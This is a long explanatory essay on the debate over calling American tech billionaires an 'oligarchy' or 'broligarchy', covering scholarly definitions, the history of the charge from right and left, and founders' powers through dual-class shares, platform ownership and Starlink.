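# The claim that tech billionaires are an oligarchy, and its critics

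## What does calling tech billionaires "oligarchs" claim?

Critics use "tech oligarch" for a technology billionaire who they say holds political power without answering to voters. Since about 2024, journalists, scholars and politicians have applied the term to a small group of American founders and investors, usually Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX and the social platform X), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jeff Bezos (Amazon), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. "Broligarchy", a slang blend of "bro" and "oligarchy", refers to the same people. This description, or the "oligarchy framing", presents these men as a threat to democracy. Critics of the framing answer that its users overrate what money buys, lump rivals together, infer beliefs from acquaintances and blame individuals for what markets and institutions do.

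Two events in January 2025 brought the word into everyday American politics. In his farewell address on January 15, *‘I Want to Warn the Country’*, President Joe Biden (2025) said that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America of extreme wealth, power and influence". He compared the danger with the robber barons, the industrial magnates of the late nineteenth century, and recalled that Americans had broken up their trusts and made the wealthy follow the same rules as everyone else. He also echoed Dwight Eisenhower's farewell warning about a military-industrial complex, saying he feared the rise of a "tech-industrial complex". Biden named no billionaire, and his remedies were mostly familiar Democratic proposals, such as higher taxes on billionaires and an end to hidden campaign money.

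Five days later Donald Trump took the oath of office with Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, close behind him. Those seats usually go to the president's family, former presidents and other honored guests, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The technology executives sat in front of Trump's cabinet nominees. Pete Hegseth, his choice for defense secretary, had to crane past Musk and Pichai to watch, according to Gulf News' *Billionaires worth $1.3 trillion embrace Trump at inauguration*. Trump dismissed Biden's warning the same day. He said the executives had all been with Biden, "and now they are all with me", and that they would get nothing from him.

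The photograph of that row has stood for the oligarchy framing ever since, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Pichai is a hired manager who did not found Google. Shou Zi Chew, the chief executive of TikTok, also attended, and Samantha Putterman (2025) pointed out in *Is the United States turning into an oligarchy?* that his platform's survival in the United States seemed to depend on Trump at the time. A seat near a president can therefore reflect a need for his favor rather than power over him.

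Political spending is better evidence. Musk's super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates, spent more than $200 million to elect Trump. The investors Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale also backed him. They are part of the "tech right", the founders, investors and writers in technology who moved to the American right, most visibly from 2024. That term describes a political allegiance, while "oligarch" describes a kind of power, so a blogger with no fortune can belong to the tech right, and George Soros, the best-known billionaire donor to liberal causes, is an oligarch in the strict sense that political scientists use.

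### Rule by the rich

"Oligarchy" is Greek for "rule by the few," but Aristotle, in *Politics*, distinguished it from democracy by whether the rich or the poor rule. The rich, he noted, happen to be few everywhere. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2025) argues in *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable* that if rule by the few were enough, every representative democracy would be an oligarchy, since members of Congress have more power than other citizens. Aristotle also distinguished oligarchy, in which the few rule for themselves, from aristocracy, in which they rule for the good of the whole country.

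Müller, like many others who write on the subject, takes his modern account from Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University. Winters's *Oligarchy* (2011) compares cases from chiefs of 2300 BCE to the present United States. He defines an oligarch as a person who controls a fortune so large that it confers political power by itself, and who can use it to protect that fortune and the rank that goes with it. Oligarchy is the politics of this "wealth defense". The definition separates oligarchs from elites in general. Winters said in FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025) that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were elites because millions of admirers gave them their power, whereas nobody votes an oligarch into power. Winters's definition also separates oligarchs, who use their money in politics with economic effects, from capitalists, who use theirs in the economy with political effects.

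Winters sorts oligarchies by who holds the weapons and who governs. Warlords fight one another for their property. Ruling oligarchs hold force and govern jointly. In a "sultanistic" oligarchy, one strongman protects the fortunes of the rest, as Suharto did in Indonesia. In a civil oligarchy, where Winters places the United States, the rich have given up force and rely on the law to protect what they own. Taxation remains a threat to them. His best example, from a 2011 essay in The American Interest, is the fight over the American income tax. The top rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Rich Americans hired lawyers, and many stopped filing returns. In 1921 their filings averaged 19 percent of the 1916 level, and among people with incomes above $1 million the rate of filing was down to a tenth. The recession of 1920–21 also shrank high incomes, so resistance may not account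 for the whole drop. Congress cut taxes on the rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and the rich went back to filing. The tax burden then moved to the merely affluent, a group about a hundred times as numerous, with plenty of education and political skill.

In that episode, each rich taxpayer could act alone and in his own interest. Winters and his colleague Benjamin Page had already argued in *Oligarchy in the United States?* (2009) that oligarchs need not hold office or conspire to prevail, and that oligarchy can exist inside a democracy. Winters thinks the rich disagree as much as everybody else on matters other than wealth defense, and he says there is no oligarchic position on abortion or immigration. He also does not think the events of 2025 began anything, and said of the alliance between the president and the billionaires that "only its visibility is new" (Connecticut Public, *'Oligarchy'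 is being used more to describe American society*, 2025).

On Winters's definition, any billionaire who spends on politics to keep his taxes low is an oligarch, whatever he thinks of elections, so the word is less of an accusation than it is in a campaign speech. Peter Hägel (2012) objected in *Billionaires*, a review of the 2011 book, that Winters's exclusive attention to wealth defense may underestimate what the very rich do with their influence. The objection is stronger now, because much of what people hold against the technology founders (their platforms, their plans for artificial intelligence, their part in government) has little to do with tax.

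Other writers reject the word because they mean something stronger by it. The economist Tyler Cowen takes oligarchy to be rule by a small, "tightly knit", self-serving and very wealthy group, and denies that America has one. He points to public budgets, in which states and cities spend mostly on schools, roads and Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and the large federal items are Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, defense and interest. Billionaires did not create those programs and do not keep them alive. This is a good argument against the idea that billionaires decide everything, but it does little to refute Winters, who claims only that the rich come close to a veto over threats to their own fortunes and does not require them to be tightly knit.

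### The Russian comparison

A student in Winters's course on oligarchs once told him that Russia has oligarchs and the United States has rich people. Many Americans hear the word that way. David Hoffman, who reported from Moscow in the 1990s, recounts the history behind it in Michigan Public's *What Americans can learn from the story of Russia's oligarchs* (2025). When the Soviet Union collapsed, a handful of young entrepreneurs got hold of state companies in industries such as oil, timber and diamonds. In 1996 they used their television stations and newspapers to get Boris Yeltsin re-elected, and received more factories as a reward. Vladimir Putin then drove out the owners of independent media, had the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky arrested in 2003, and replaced them with his own men.

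Critics say the word is wrong for people who built companies. Michael Dresdale (2026), in *The Oligarchy Myth*, argues that someone who earns a billion dollars from a product that hundreds of millions of people freely use has done them a service. He cites *The Economist*'s crony-capitalism index, which measures how much billionaire wealth comes from sectors that depend on the state, such as mining, telecoms, casinos and defense. In 2023, billionaire wealth from these sectors equaled 19 percent of GDP in Russia and 2 percent in the United States.

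Ben Burgis (2025), a columnist for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, has two replies. The first is that American fortunes also depend on the state. Musk has earned tens of billions of dollars from government contracts, and public loans and contracts kept SpaceX and Tesla going in their early years. The second is that an oligarch is anyone who exercises great power, however he got his money. Burgis thinks American billionaires now have more political power than Russian ones, who under Putin gave up meddling in politics in return for security. The second reply is stronger. Dresdale's index shows where fortunes come from, but a man who earned every dollar in open competition could still use the money to govern people who never chose him. Hoffman, who agrees that Americans mostly built their own companies, also focuses on power. He does not mind rich friends at the White House, but he objects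 to unelected rich men making public decisions.

The comparison with Russia also raises the question of who ends up in charge. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said at an event reported by Harvard Kennedy School that American business seemed to be moving toward a Russian pattern, in which every company needs a protector in or near the government. Dresdale, who dislikes the word "oligarchy", has a similar worry. He criticizes Trump for intervening personally in drug approvals, merger reviews and broadcast licenses, and thinks the real threat to pluralism is government interference in business. If that is right, some of the men in the inauguration row seemed to depend on the government more than they controlled it.

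### Technology fortunes as a special case

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes the fullest scholarly attempt to say what is different about technology in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025). She defines oligarchy as extreme concentrations of wealth that their owners use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. In her account, tech oligarchs control both such a fortune and an infrastructure through which other people communicate and are governed. Legal arrangements that leave founders in control of their companies are a large part of her explanation. She finds Winters's picture of the civil oligarch incomplete because the very rich also practice "wealth offense", ways of multiplying money that are open only to them. She also goes much further than Winters on motives, writing that tech oligarchs are working to define a human future that they alone control.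 Cohen calls her theory speculative, and the claim about motives needs the most support because it depends on what particular men want.

In *The battle between autocracy and democracy has blinded us*, Wendell Wallach (2022), an ethicist at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, argued that tech magnates "fall short of being oligarchs". He was comparing them with the oligarchs who overthrew Athenian democracy in 411 BC. Beyond a general desire to keep their privileges, he wrote, today's magnates show no collective interest in ruling directly and no ability to do so. He also noted that their politics differ, contrasting the liberal ideals behind Bezos's purchase of *The Washington Post* with Thiel's conservatism and Musk's professed libertarianism. Yet he called them "oligarchs" later in the same essay and ended by fearing "a modern form of oligarchy". His reason was that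 social platforms break up public debate, which makes it harder for anyone to organize against the platforms' owners, who benefit from the disorder without having planned it.

Part of Wallach's objection has been weaker since 2025, when Trump put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body meant to cut federal spending and staff. That was much closer to direct rule than anything Wallach saw in 2022. Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Putterman that America was "just not comparable" with Russia in the 1990s, but that a federal contractor making key decisions about government efficiency and procurement was certainly an oligarchic situation. DOGE does not undermine the other part of the objection, that these men have no collective project, because only one of them ran it.

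Calling tech billionaires "oligarchs" differs from accusing them of "technofascism" or "technofeudalism." "Technofascism" is an authoritarian and usually nationalist politics that uses technology to exercise power. An opinion writer in the Taipei Times (2025) explicitly distinguished it from Biden's warning, seeing less danger in "a fascism of blood and soil" than in a nihilistic capitalism driven only by profit. "Technofeudalism" is the theory that platform owners live more off charges for access, as lords lived off land, than off profits in competitive markets.

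### Four claims in one word

A senator or columnist who calls Musk or Zuckerberg an oligarch may be making any of four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

- The founders hold unaccountable power. Company charters, election spending and the record of what governments have managed to stop all bear on this.
- They want to weaken democracy. This is about intentions, so the best evidence is what they have said and done themselves.
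- They act together. Joint projects and shared money would support it, and open rivalry counts against it.
- They are personally the cause. To show this, one has to argue that other people in the same positions would have acted differently.

Scholars who use the word do not all make the same claims. Cohen makes a version of each, though at the Harvard event she said only that the tech oligarchs "sometimes" work in concert. Winters insists that oligarchs have power, but he says this power needs no coordination and resists reading the word as a claim about particular people. He told Democracy Now! in 2026 that the famous names were different twenty years ago and will be different again in twenty years.

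One decision shows that evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's outside fact-checking program in the United States. Critics saw a bid for Trump's favor, according to Putterman, whose employer, PolitiFact, was one of the fact-checkers. The public had no say, and Zuckerberg's shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so the decision is fair evidence of unaccountable power. We can infer little from it about whether he wants a weaker democracy. Trump had once threatened him with life in prison, as Fortune (2025) recalled that month, so he may only have wanted to be left alone. The decision is also little evidence that tech billionaires act together, since Zuckerberg did not need Musk's agreement. X competes with Meta, and Musk had once challenged him to a cage match. If any chief executive would have given way under the same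 pressure, Zuckerberg was not personally the cause, though he still had the power to make the decision.

Different facts would give different answers. If two platform owners agreed to drop their fact-checkers on the same day purely to save money, they would be acting together without intending to harm democracy. If an owner dropped them to damage democracy but had to bring them back when his advertisers left, he would have the intention but not the unaccountable power. If an owner dropped them on a whim that no other executive shared, he would personally be the cause but would have acted alone.

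## Where did the framing come from, and who has used it?

Critics attacked the tech industry's politics before they called its leaders oligarchs. In 1995 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media theorists at the University of Westminster in London, published "The Californian Ideology", an essay about the outlook of West Coast programmers, entrepreneurs and the writers of *Wired* magazine. They argued that a faith in technology had joined the hippies' dislike of authority to the yuppies' love of markets. Believers expected computer networks to free the individual and leave government with little to do. Barbrook and Cameron replied that public money had built much of the computing industry, and that the new freedom would mostly reach people who could pay for it. Paulina Borsook, who had written for *Wired*, made a similar criticism in *Cyberselfish* (2000). She found it absurd that people who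 owed so much to government research should despise government.

These three writers were criticizing a culture shared by many thousands of engineers, not accusing particular billionaires of plotting anything. They feared that a rich industry would refuse to support public institutions. Almost every later version of the oligarchy framing includes their main observation, that the industry preaches independence from a state that pays many of its bills.

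### The charge from the right and centre

The word "oligarch" came from writers who disliked the industry's ties to Democrats. Kotkin (2013), in *America's New Oligarchs*, described a new ruling class of technology executives who had "invested heavily in Obama". Joel Kotkin, who writes about cities and class at Chapman University in California, complained that they paid little tax and employed few Americans. Google was worth about five times as much as General Motors and had a quarter of its workers. He also pointed to their grip on their own companies. Zuckerberg owned 29.3 percent of Facebook, and three men controlled roughly two-thirds of the voting stock at Google, while no direct shareholder owned even 1 percent of GM or Ford. (He overlooked the special shares that give the Ford family 40 percent of the votes at Ford.)

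Kotkin's main example was Fwd.us, a lobbying group that Zuckerberg was funding to win immigration reform, including more visas for skilled foreign workers. The group had separate arms to court the left and the right. It boasted in its prospectus that "we control massive distribution channels, both as companies and individuals". Facebook spent $351,000 on lobbying in all of 2010 and $2.45 million in the first quarter of 2013.

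By 2019 Kotkin's tone was darker. In *The Tech Oligarchs Are Going to Destroy Democracy*, he quoted Winters's definition of oligarchy but applied the word to five companies. That stretches the definition, since Winters's oligarchs are people defending their own fortunes. Kotkin feared that Google could tilt what people saw toward its own politics and that platforms would go on expelling groups they disliked. He wrote that the oligarchs wanted to destroy Donald Trump and were pinning their hopes on Kamala Harris. He also wrote that Trump would leave office as the leader of a failed "peasant rebellion", while the oligarchs' information empire could last for decades. The companies did grow, as Kotkin predicted, but he was wrong about whom their owners would support. Less than six years later, the heads of several of those companies sat behind Trump at his inauguration.

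Republican politicians made a similar charge. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter, and at a hearing Senator Ted Cruz asked Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, "who the hell elected you". That December Trump vetoed a defense bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Twitter and Facebook suspended his accounts after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Later that year Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, published *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, in which he accused the companies of holding too much power and using it against conservatives.

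Cruz's question expressed the first of the four claims, that the founders hold unaccountable power. It was a fair question, because the executives who banned a sitting president from their platforms did have that power, whether or not they used it well. Republicans lost the best example for their complaint when Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and then let Trump back on.

### The turn of 2024

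Adrienne LaFrance, the executive editor of *The Atlantic*, made the case from the liberal side before the industry's move to Trump was clear. In *The Despots of Silicon Valley* (2024), she argued that technology leaders share a coherent ideology, which she called "authoritarian technocracy". In her account, they believe that they should build whatever can be built and that nobody should constrain them. The magazine's podcast *The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism* gave the ideology its lasting name, "techno-authoritarianism".

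LaFrance drew on the history of the original technocrats, a group of New York engineers who, after the First World War, wanted experts to replace elected government. She also drew on the Italian futurist poet F. T. Marinetti, who glorified speed and machines and later wrote a fascist manifesto. Marc Andreessen quoted Marinetti with approval in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. LaFrance called Andreessen's text extremist but not fascist, and she said that futurism need not have ended in fascism. Some of her other evidence is weaker. She opened with messages in which Zuckerberg, as a student, mocked his classmates for trusting him with their data. These are better evidence of his character as a young man than of his plans for democracy.

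She also thought the main dangers were "not at this point political, at least not in the traditional sense". She warned readers not to let their worry about authoritarian Republicans distract them from a second threat in California. The two threats seemed to merge in July 2024, when Trump chose as his running mate JD Vance, a former venture capitalist whom Peter Thiel had employed and funded.

The Vance announcement also brought "broligarch" into the newspapers. Carole Cadwalladr, the British journalist who had exposed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data, wrote in *The Observer* on July 20 that Thiel was betting on a "new super-class of broligarchs". She says she coined the concept, but the word is older. The Wordorigins entry *broligarchy* (2024) lists a 2009 tweet saying "the broligarchy has spoken", a 2011 Urban Dictionary example about a beer-pong table, and a 2018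 tweet calling Musk a "Broligarch". Merriam-Webster credits Cadwalladr with the specific sense of an oligarchy of male tech billionaires, which seems right if "credits" means that she made it popular. The word stayed somewhat comic for a while, but by February 2025 it was "no longer a joking matter", according to Prospect's *The rise of the broligarchy* (2025).

Cadwalladr argues that technology companies are merging with the state. In *How to Survive the Broligarchy* (2025), she defined the result as "tyranny + surveillance tools" and advised readers to act as if Meta were the Stasi, the East German secret police. The column was more a warning than a description, since Trump had not yet taken office when she first wrote it. She has since gone further, saying in DW's *Inside the Broligarchy* (2026) that the world is accelerating toward "a techno-fascist future".

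Brooke Harrington, a Dartmouth College sociologist who trained as a wealth manager to study how the very rich hide their money, gave the word "broligarch" its academic definition. In August 2024 she wrote in *The Atlantic* that men such as Musk and Thiel "see any form of constraint as illegitimate", a line that HOLO's *Brooke Harrington Parses the New Broligarchy* (2024) quoted. That November, in the journalist Gil Durán's published interview *How the 'Broligarchs' plan to use Trump* (2024), she defined broligarchs as male billionaires, mostly in technology and finance, whose politics mix libertarianism with an adolescent science-fiction fantasy in which they are born to rule. She said older oligarchs had been content with low taxes and light regulation, while these men wanted alternatives to the nation-state.

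Harrington's research supports part of this. Over 17 years, financial advisers told her repeatedly that their richest clients considered themselves above nationality and law. One said that some of his clients believed they were descended from the pharaohs. But the clients were anonymous, and nothing suggests that they were technology founders, so the interviews are evidence about the very rich in general. Her claim that the founders have a program of their own rests on their public statements and on what they fund, such as a self-governing settlement in Honduras. She correctly doubted that the alliance with Trump would be stable, because everyone in it was transactional and the egos were enormous.

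Journalists disagreed about whether the industry had changed at all. The Intercept's *Tech Billionaires Love Trump Now* (2024) traced Silicon Valley's right-wing history back more than a century. Soon after the election, Boston radio station WBUR's *Silicon Valley's reign over tech, money and politics* featured two guests who were more cautious. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked if Musk and Thiel were a new oligarchy, answered "yes and no" and doubted that their influence would last. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who wrote *The Tech Coup* (2024), blamed governments of left and right for leaving the companies unregulated. She thought the Trump alliance revealed a transfer of power that had been under way for years, and she noted that many rich Californians had backed Harris.

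### Sanders and Bannon

After Biden's farewell speech and the inauguration, politicians became the main users of the word "oligarchy". In February 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a democratic socialist, began his "Fighting Oligarchy" tour, where Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez often joined him. He had been warning of oligarchy since before his first presidential campaign, and he meant the whole "billionaire class", including bankers, drug companies and oil companies. Sanders saw Musk's place in the government as the most vivid proof of what he already believed.

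The populist right had its own version of the framing. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now the host of the *War Room* podcast, had attacked Musk over visas for skilled foreign workers, the issue on which Kotkin had attacked Zuckerberg in 2013. At the end of January 2025 *The New York Times* published an interview with him headlined "Steve Bannon on 'Broligarchs' vs. Populism". Sanders saw the row of billionaires at the inauguration as proof that they had captured the president, but Bannon told ABC News that Trump had broken the oligarchs and that they had come to surrender. Bannon has reason to prefer this account, since his standing depends on Trump's. *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness*, an essay from the Vienna research institute IWM, holds that Trump's technology allies had pushed Bannon aside.

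### *The Nerd Reich*

The fullest popular statement of the oligarchy framing is Durán's book *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*, published in August 2026. Durán spent 15 years in California politics, working for the Democrats Dianne Feinstein, Jerry Brown and Kamala Harris, before returning to journalism. He argues that a small circle of billionaires and venture capitalists believes technology will make democracy obsolete and wants to speed this up, so the damage to democracy is their goal rather than a side effect of seeking profit.

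In Fresh Air's *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'*, Durán traces the ideas to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted digital money and automation would bring down nation-states and leave a "cognitive elite" in charge. He says Thiel has credited the book as one of his reasons for starting PayPal. In his account, Thiel passed the idea to others, including Andreessen and Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who wants online communities to buy land and found their own countries, or "network states". Thiel also promoted Curtis Yarvin, the blogger who wants a chief executive to run the country with the powers of a dictator. The ideas reached the White House through Vance and the donors of 2024.

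Durán relies almost entirely on public sources, such as essays, speeches, podcasts, and the work of other reporters. He asked his main subjects for interviews. Most did not answer, but Yarvin sent many long emails. The title came from someone in the cryptocurrency business, who wrote to Durán that people there had been calling these men "the Nerd Reich" for years.

The book's strength is its use of the public record, which answers the simplest form of the charge that Durán is a conspiracy theorist. Srinivasan proposed on a 2023 podcast that the "gray tribe" of technology people should join the Republicans to drive Democrats out of San Francisco. His movement posts videos of its annual conference. Durán can also be more exact than his allies. Harrington had told him that Thiel thought it was a mistake to give women the vote. On Fresh Air, Durán added that after an outcry over a 2009 essay,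 Thiel had denied wanting to take the vote away.

The argument is weaker when it moves from what the men read to what they did. Durán says that Thiel has made moves "clearly based on the book", which only someone who knows the book would recognize. A person who reads Thiel's career that way will find the book's influence everywhere, even in PayPal, which grew by moving ordinary dollars between ordinary people and was sold by its founders to eBay. Durán also finds it strange that Thiel called government fundamentally evil in 2010 while his company Palantir was living on government contracts. Thiel's slogans may be a poor guide to his conduct. Segal had made a related point on WBUR, that companies around Thiel depend on defense spending and so will want an active state.

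Durán also treats the industry's two political phases differently. He explains its Democratic years as self-interest, because Democrats held power and awarded contracts, but calls the Trump years an unmasking of its true politics, even though Trump also held power and awarded contracts. The evidence for a real conversion is good for a few men, such as Andreessen, who wrote a manifesto, but much weaker for Zuckerberg or Bezos. Durán didn't offer enough support in the interview for grouping them all into one "cult". He conceded that some people would not count California Forever, a city that investors want to build northeast of San Francisco, as a network state, but asked why billionaires suddenly need to build cities, to which property development is a likely answer.

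The reviews were friendly on the whole. Book Marks, a website that collects reviews, quotes five. One critic praised Durán's command of facts that most people know separately. Another noted that there is "not a lot of original reporting" but valued his guide to the fringe sources, and a third thought the book's ambition sometimes hampered it. The best-known remark is that describing Durán's thesis "makes it sound like a work of conspiracy theory". The reviewer did not mean this as a dismissal, and went on to call the founders "whackos" with too much influence whom voters could still reject. Tonya Mosley, the host of *Fresh Air*, raised the same worry with Durán. He answered that friends had once looked at him as if he had three heads and that other people had now caught up. His earlier answer, that the men said these things on the record, was better, because this one only describes public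 opinion.

### Two accounts that rely less on plots

Timothy Noah's April 2026 essay in The New Republic, *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, describes the industry's moral decline. In his account, computing once belonged to people like Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* was an essential guide for the 1960s counterculture. Then the companies grew into monopolies, and three events during Biden's presidency completed the change: Lina Khan, a champion of antitrust enforcement, became head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021; ChatGPT set off a race to invest in artificial intelligence in 2022; and Trump won the 2024 election. Noah thinks today's founders are worse than the robber barons, who at least believed in democracy as something they could buy.

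Noah's own sources complicate his story of the founders' fall from grace. Kara Swisher, who has covered the industry for three decades, told him, "I never thought they were liberal." Brand pointed out that Wikipedia, the Internet Archive and open-source software still flourish. Barbrook and Cameron had argued in 1995 that the hippie and the entrepreneur were already the same person, which leaves little room for a later fall. But Noah is persuasive that the founders have an ordinary financial motive. In 2026 four companies were due to spend $670 billion on AI, about 2.1 percent of American GDP, and people with that much at stake will fight regulation whatever they think of elections.

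He also gives the best figures on the industry's shift toward Republicans. In 2020, 98 percent of its donations went to Democrats. By late 2025, according to the nonprofit Public Citizen, nearly three-quarters of its political spending went to Republicans. But Musk alone accounted for nearly half of the total, and the rest was split roughly evenly between the parties.

The economist Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus professor at Stanford, gives individual founders the least weight. Kurz (2024), in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, described how Gilded Age monopolists justified themselves, with John D. Rockefeller calling monopoly "the law of God". Theodore Roosevelt's antitrust cases and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal ended that period. From 1981, a return to laissez-faire policy produced what Kurz calls the "techno-winner-takes-all" economy. His book *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*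 appeared in May 2026. Green (2026), in *'Capitalism has to become more humane'*, an interview for *The Guardian*, reported his view that technology moguls have long thought themselves superior beings with a natural right to shape society. In the interview, Kurz treats the present as an extreme case of a pattern that has recurred since industrialization. His account therefore doesn't depend on a plot or on the influence of *The Sovereign Individual*. If he is right, different founders with the same monopolies would act much the same way, and a government could fix the problem without knowing what any of them believes.

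Other kinds of scholars have also started to use the slang term "broligarchy." In the preprint *Conceptualising broligarchy* (2026), the British sociologist Alison Phipps calls the term "undertheorized" and argues that owning platforms separates these men from earlier oligarchs. She also defines broligarchy as a "matrix of cooperation" between influential men, which builds the third claim, that they act together, into the meaning of the word. Evidence should decide whether they cooperate, especially since she also mentions the cage fight that Musk and Zuckerberg planned against each other.

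### What changed when the accusers changed sides

In 2013 and 2019 the people called oligarchs were mostly executives who gave to Democrats, and critics feared they would silence conservatives. By 2025 they were mostly men who gave to Trump, and critics feared they would help him dismantle democratic government. The second claim, about intentions, changed most. Kotkin accused the oligarchs of arrogance and greed and thought their monopolies would harm democracy, while Durán accuses them of wanting to end it. The proposed remedies changed too, though an old one sometimes returned for a different reason. Trump wanted to repeal Section 230 because platforms removed too much content, and Noah would like to repeal it because they remove too little.

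The evidence offered for the first claim, that tech billionaires hold unaccountable power, has hardly changed. In 2013 Kotkin listed founders' voting shares, market dominance, lobbying, low taxes and control of information, and Phipps and Noah give much the same list in 2026. Accusers with opposite politics have reached the same conclusion about power, which is some reason to think that conclusion does not depend on whose side the billionaires are on. We cannot say this of the claims about the billionaires' intentions, which have tended to change with their political donations.

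Quillette's *The Changing Politics of Oligarchy*, published in April 2025, explains both periods by arguing that oligarchs have "no permanent politics, just interests". On this view the alliance with Trump was mostly a matter of convenience, which Durán had denied five months earlier. Most of the very rich in technology still leaned Democratic, and those who moved furthest, such as Musk and the founders of defense companies, needed factories and government orders in the United States. Bannon, too, expects the industry to go back to the Democrats. If it does, the Republicans who complained in 2020 will probably start using the word "oligarch" again. Zuckerberg, who has appeared in nearly every version of the charge since 2013, will still have most of the votes at Meta.

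## What powers do the founders hold, and can the government take them away?

Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes because the company's charter divides its stock into two classes. Class A shares, the kind the public buys, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. According to Meta's proxy statement to shareholders, the company had about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 343 million Class B shares in the spring of 2025, and Zuckerberg held nearly all of the Class B. His 342 million shares made up between 13 and 14 percent of the company but carried about 3.4 billion of its 5.6 billion votes, or 61 percent.

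A founder who holds all of a company's ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of the company, because each of those shares offsets ten ordinary ones. Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his stake and still hold most of the votes. Outside investors regularly propose one vote per share, and he votes the proposals down. They also could not stop him from funding Meta's virtual-reality division as it lost more than $70 billion in five years.

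Corporate lawyers first used two classes of stock so that closely held firms, such as publishers, could raise money from the public without losing control. In the 1980s companies used them to fend off hostile takeovers, and around 2000 technology startups adopted them to keep founders in charge after going public, as Cohen recounts. At Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded, the three founders hold a third class of stock that guarantees them a combined 49.99 percent of the votes.

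Other famous founders don't have such control. Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon, which has a single class of stock. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he got his job back within five days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave with him. In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Musk's Tesla pay package, then worth about $56 billion, finding that he had controlled the board members who approved it. Musk then moved Tesla's legal home to Texas. Delaware gets a large part of its revenue from company fees, and its legislators loosened the rules for controlling shareholders in 2025 because they feared other firms would follow Tesla. In December 2025, Delaware's supreme court restored the package.

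Congress could end founder control. From the 1920s until the 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange refused to list most companies whose shares carried unequal votes (Ford was a rare exception). The Securities and Exchange Commission tried to bring back part of that rule in 1988, but a federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had not given it the power. A milder reform, which many pension funds favor, would turn shares with extra votes into ordinary ones after seven years.

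### The owner of X

Musk controlled Twitter without special shares because he became its majority owner when he bought it for $44 billion. In 2025 he merged the company, by then called X, with his artificial-intelligence firm xAI. He had an even larger stake in xAI, so X's other investors ended up with less say. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026.

The owner of a platform decides who may post and what other people see. Cohen says technology leaders have used this power against opinions they dislike, and one of her examples is X's suspension of the account "White Dudes for Harris" after it held a successful fundraiser in 2024. The suspension alone does not show that Musk ordered it. There is better evidence that the feed can move opinion. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues paid American users of X to spend seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic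 feed or a chronological one. People who switched to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on policy priorities, the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. They did not change their party, and switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, partly because people kept following the activists it had shown them. The experiment does not show whether Musk intended the effect.

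Foreign governments have made X obey. In August 2024 a Brazilian supreme court justice blocked the platform nationwide after Musk refused to remove accounts as the court had ordered. X gave in within six weeks, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking EU transparency rules. This time the American government defended the platform, and later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the European law, and four campaigners from entering the United States. Farrell had said in mid-2025 that the administration was willing to punish Europe for regulating platforms.

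The Constitution protects platforms' American owners. The Supreme Court said in 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that a platform's choices about what to show in its feed are a form of expression, so the government can't simply order Musk to change his. Foreign owners have less protection. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Trump then declined to enforce the law for a year, until a group of investors took over the American business. He had a good deal of say over who they were, and they included Oracle, whose co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a Trump ally.

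### Satellites, clouds and models

Some governments depend on a founder's company for things they cannot quickly get elsewhere. In *The Rich Are Not Like You and Me*, Farrell quotes a Reuters investigation of the most serious case. In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in areas including Kherson. Ukrainian troops lost their connections and failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Reuters relied on three people who knew of the order and believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

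Pentagon officials held a series of meetings about what to do. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a set of six essays by scholars of international politics, quotes one official's recollection that "it wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract". An under secretary of defense ended up negotiating with Musk by phone. Then, in 2023, the Pentagon used its position as a large customer to sign a contract for Starlink's service in Ukraine, which gave it the contractual rights it had lacked.

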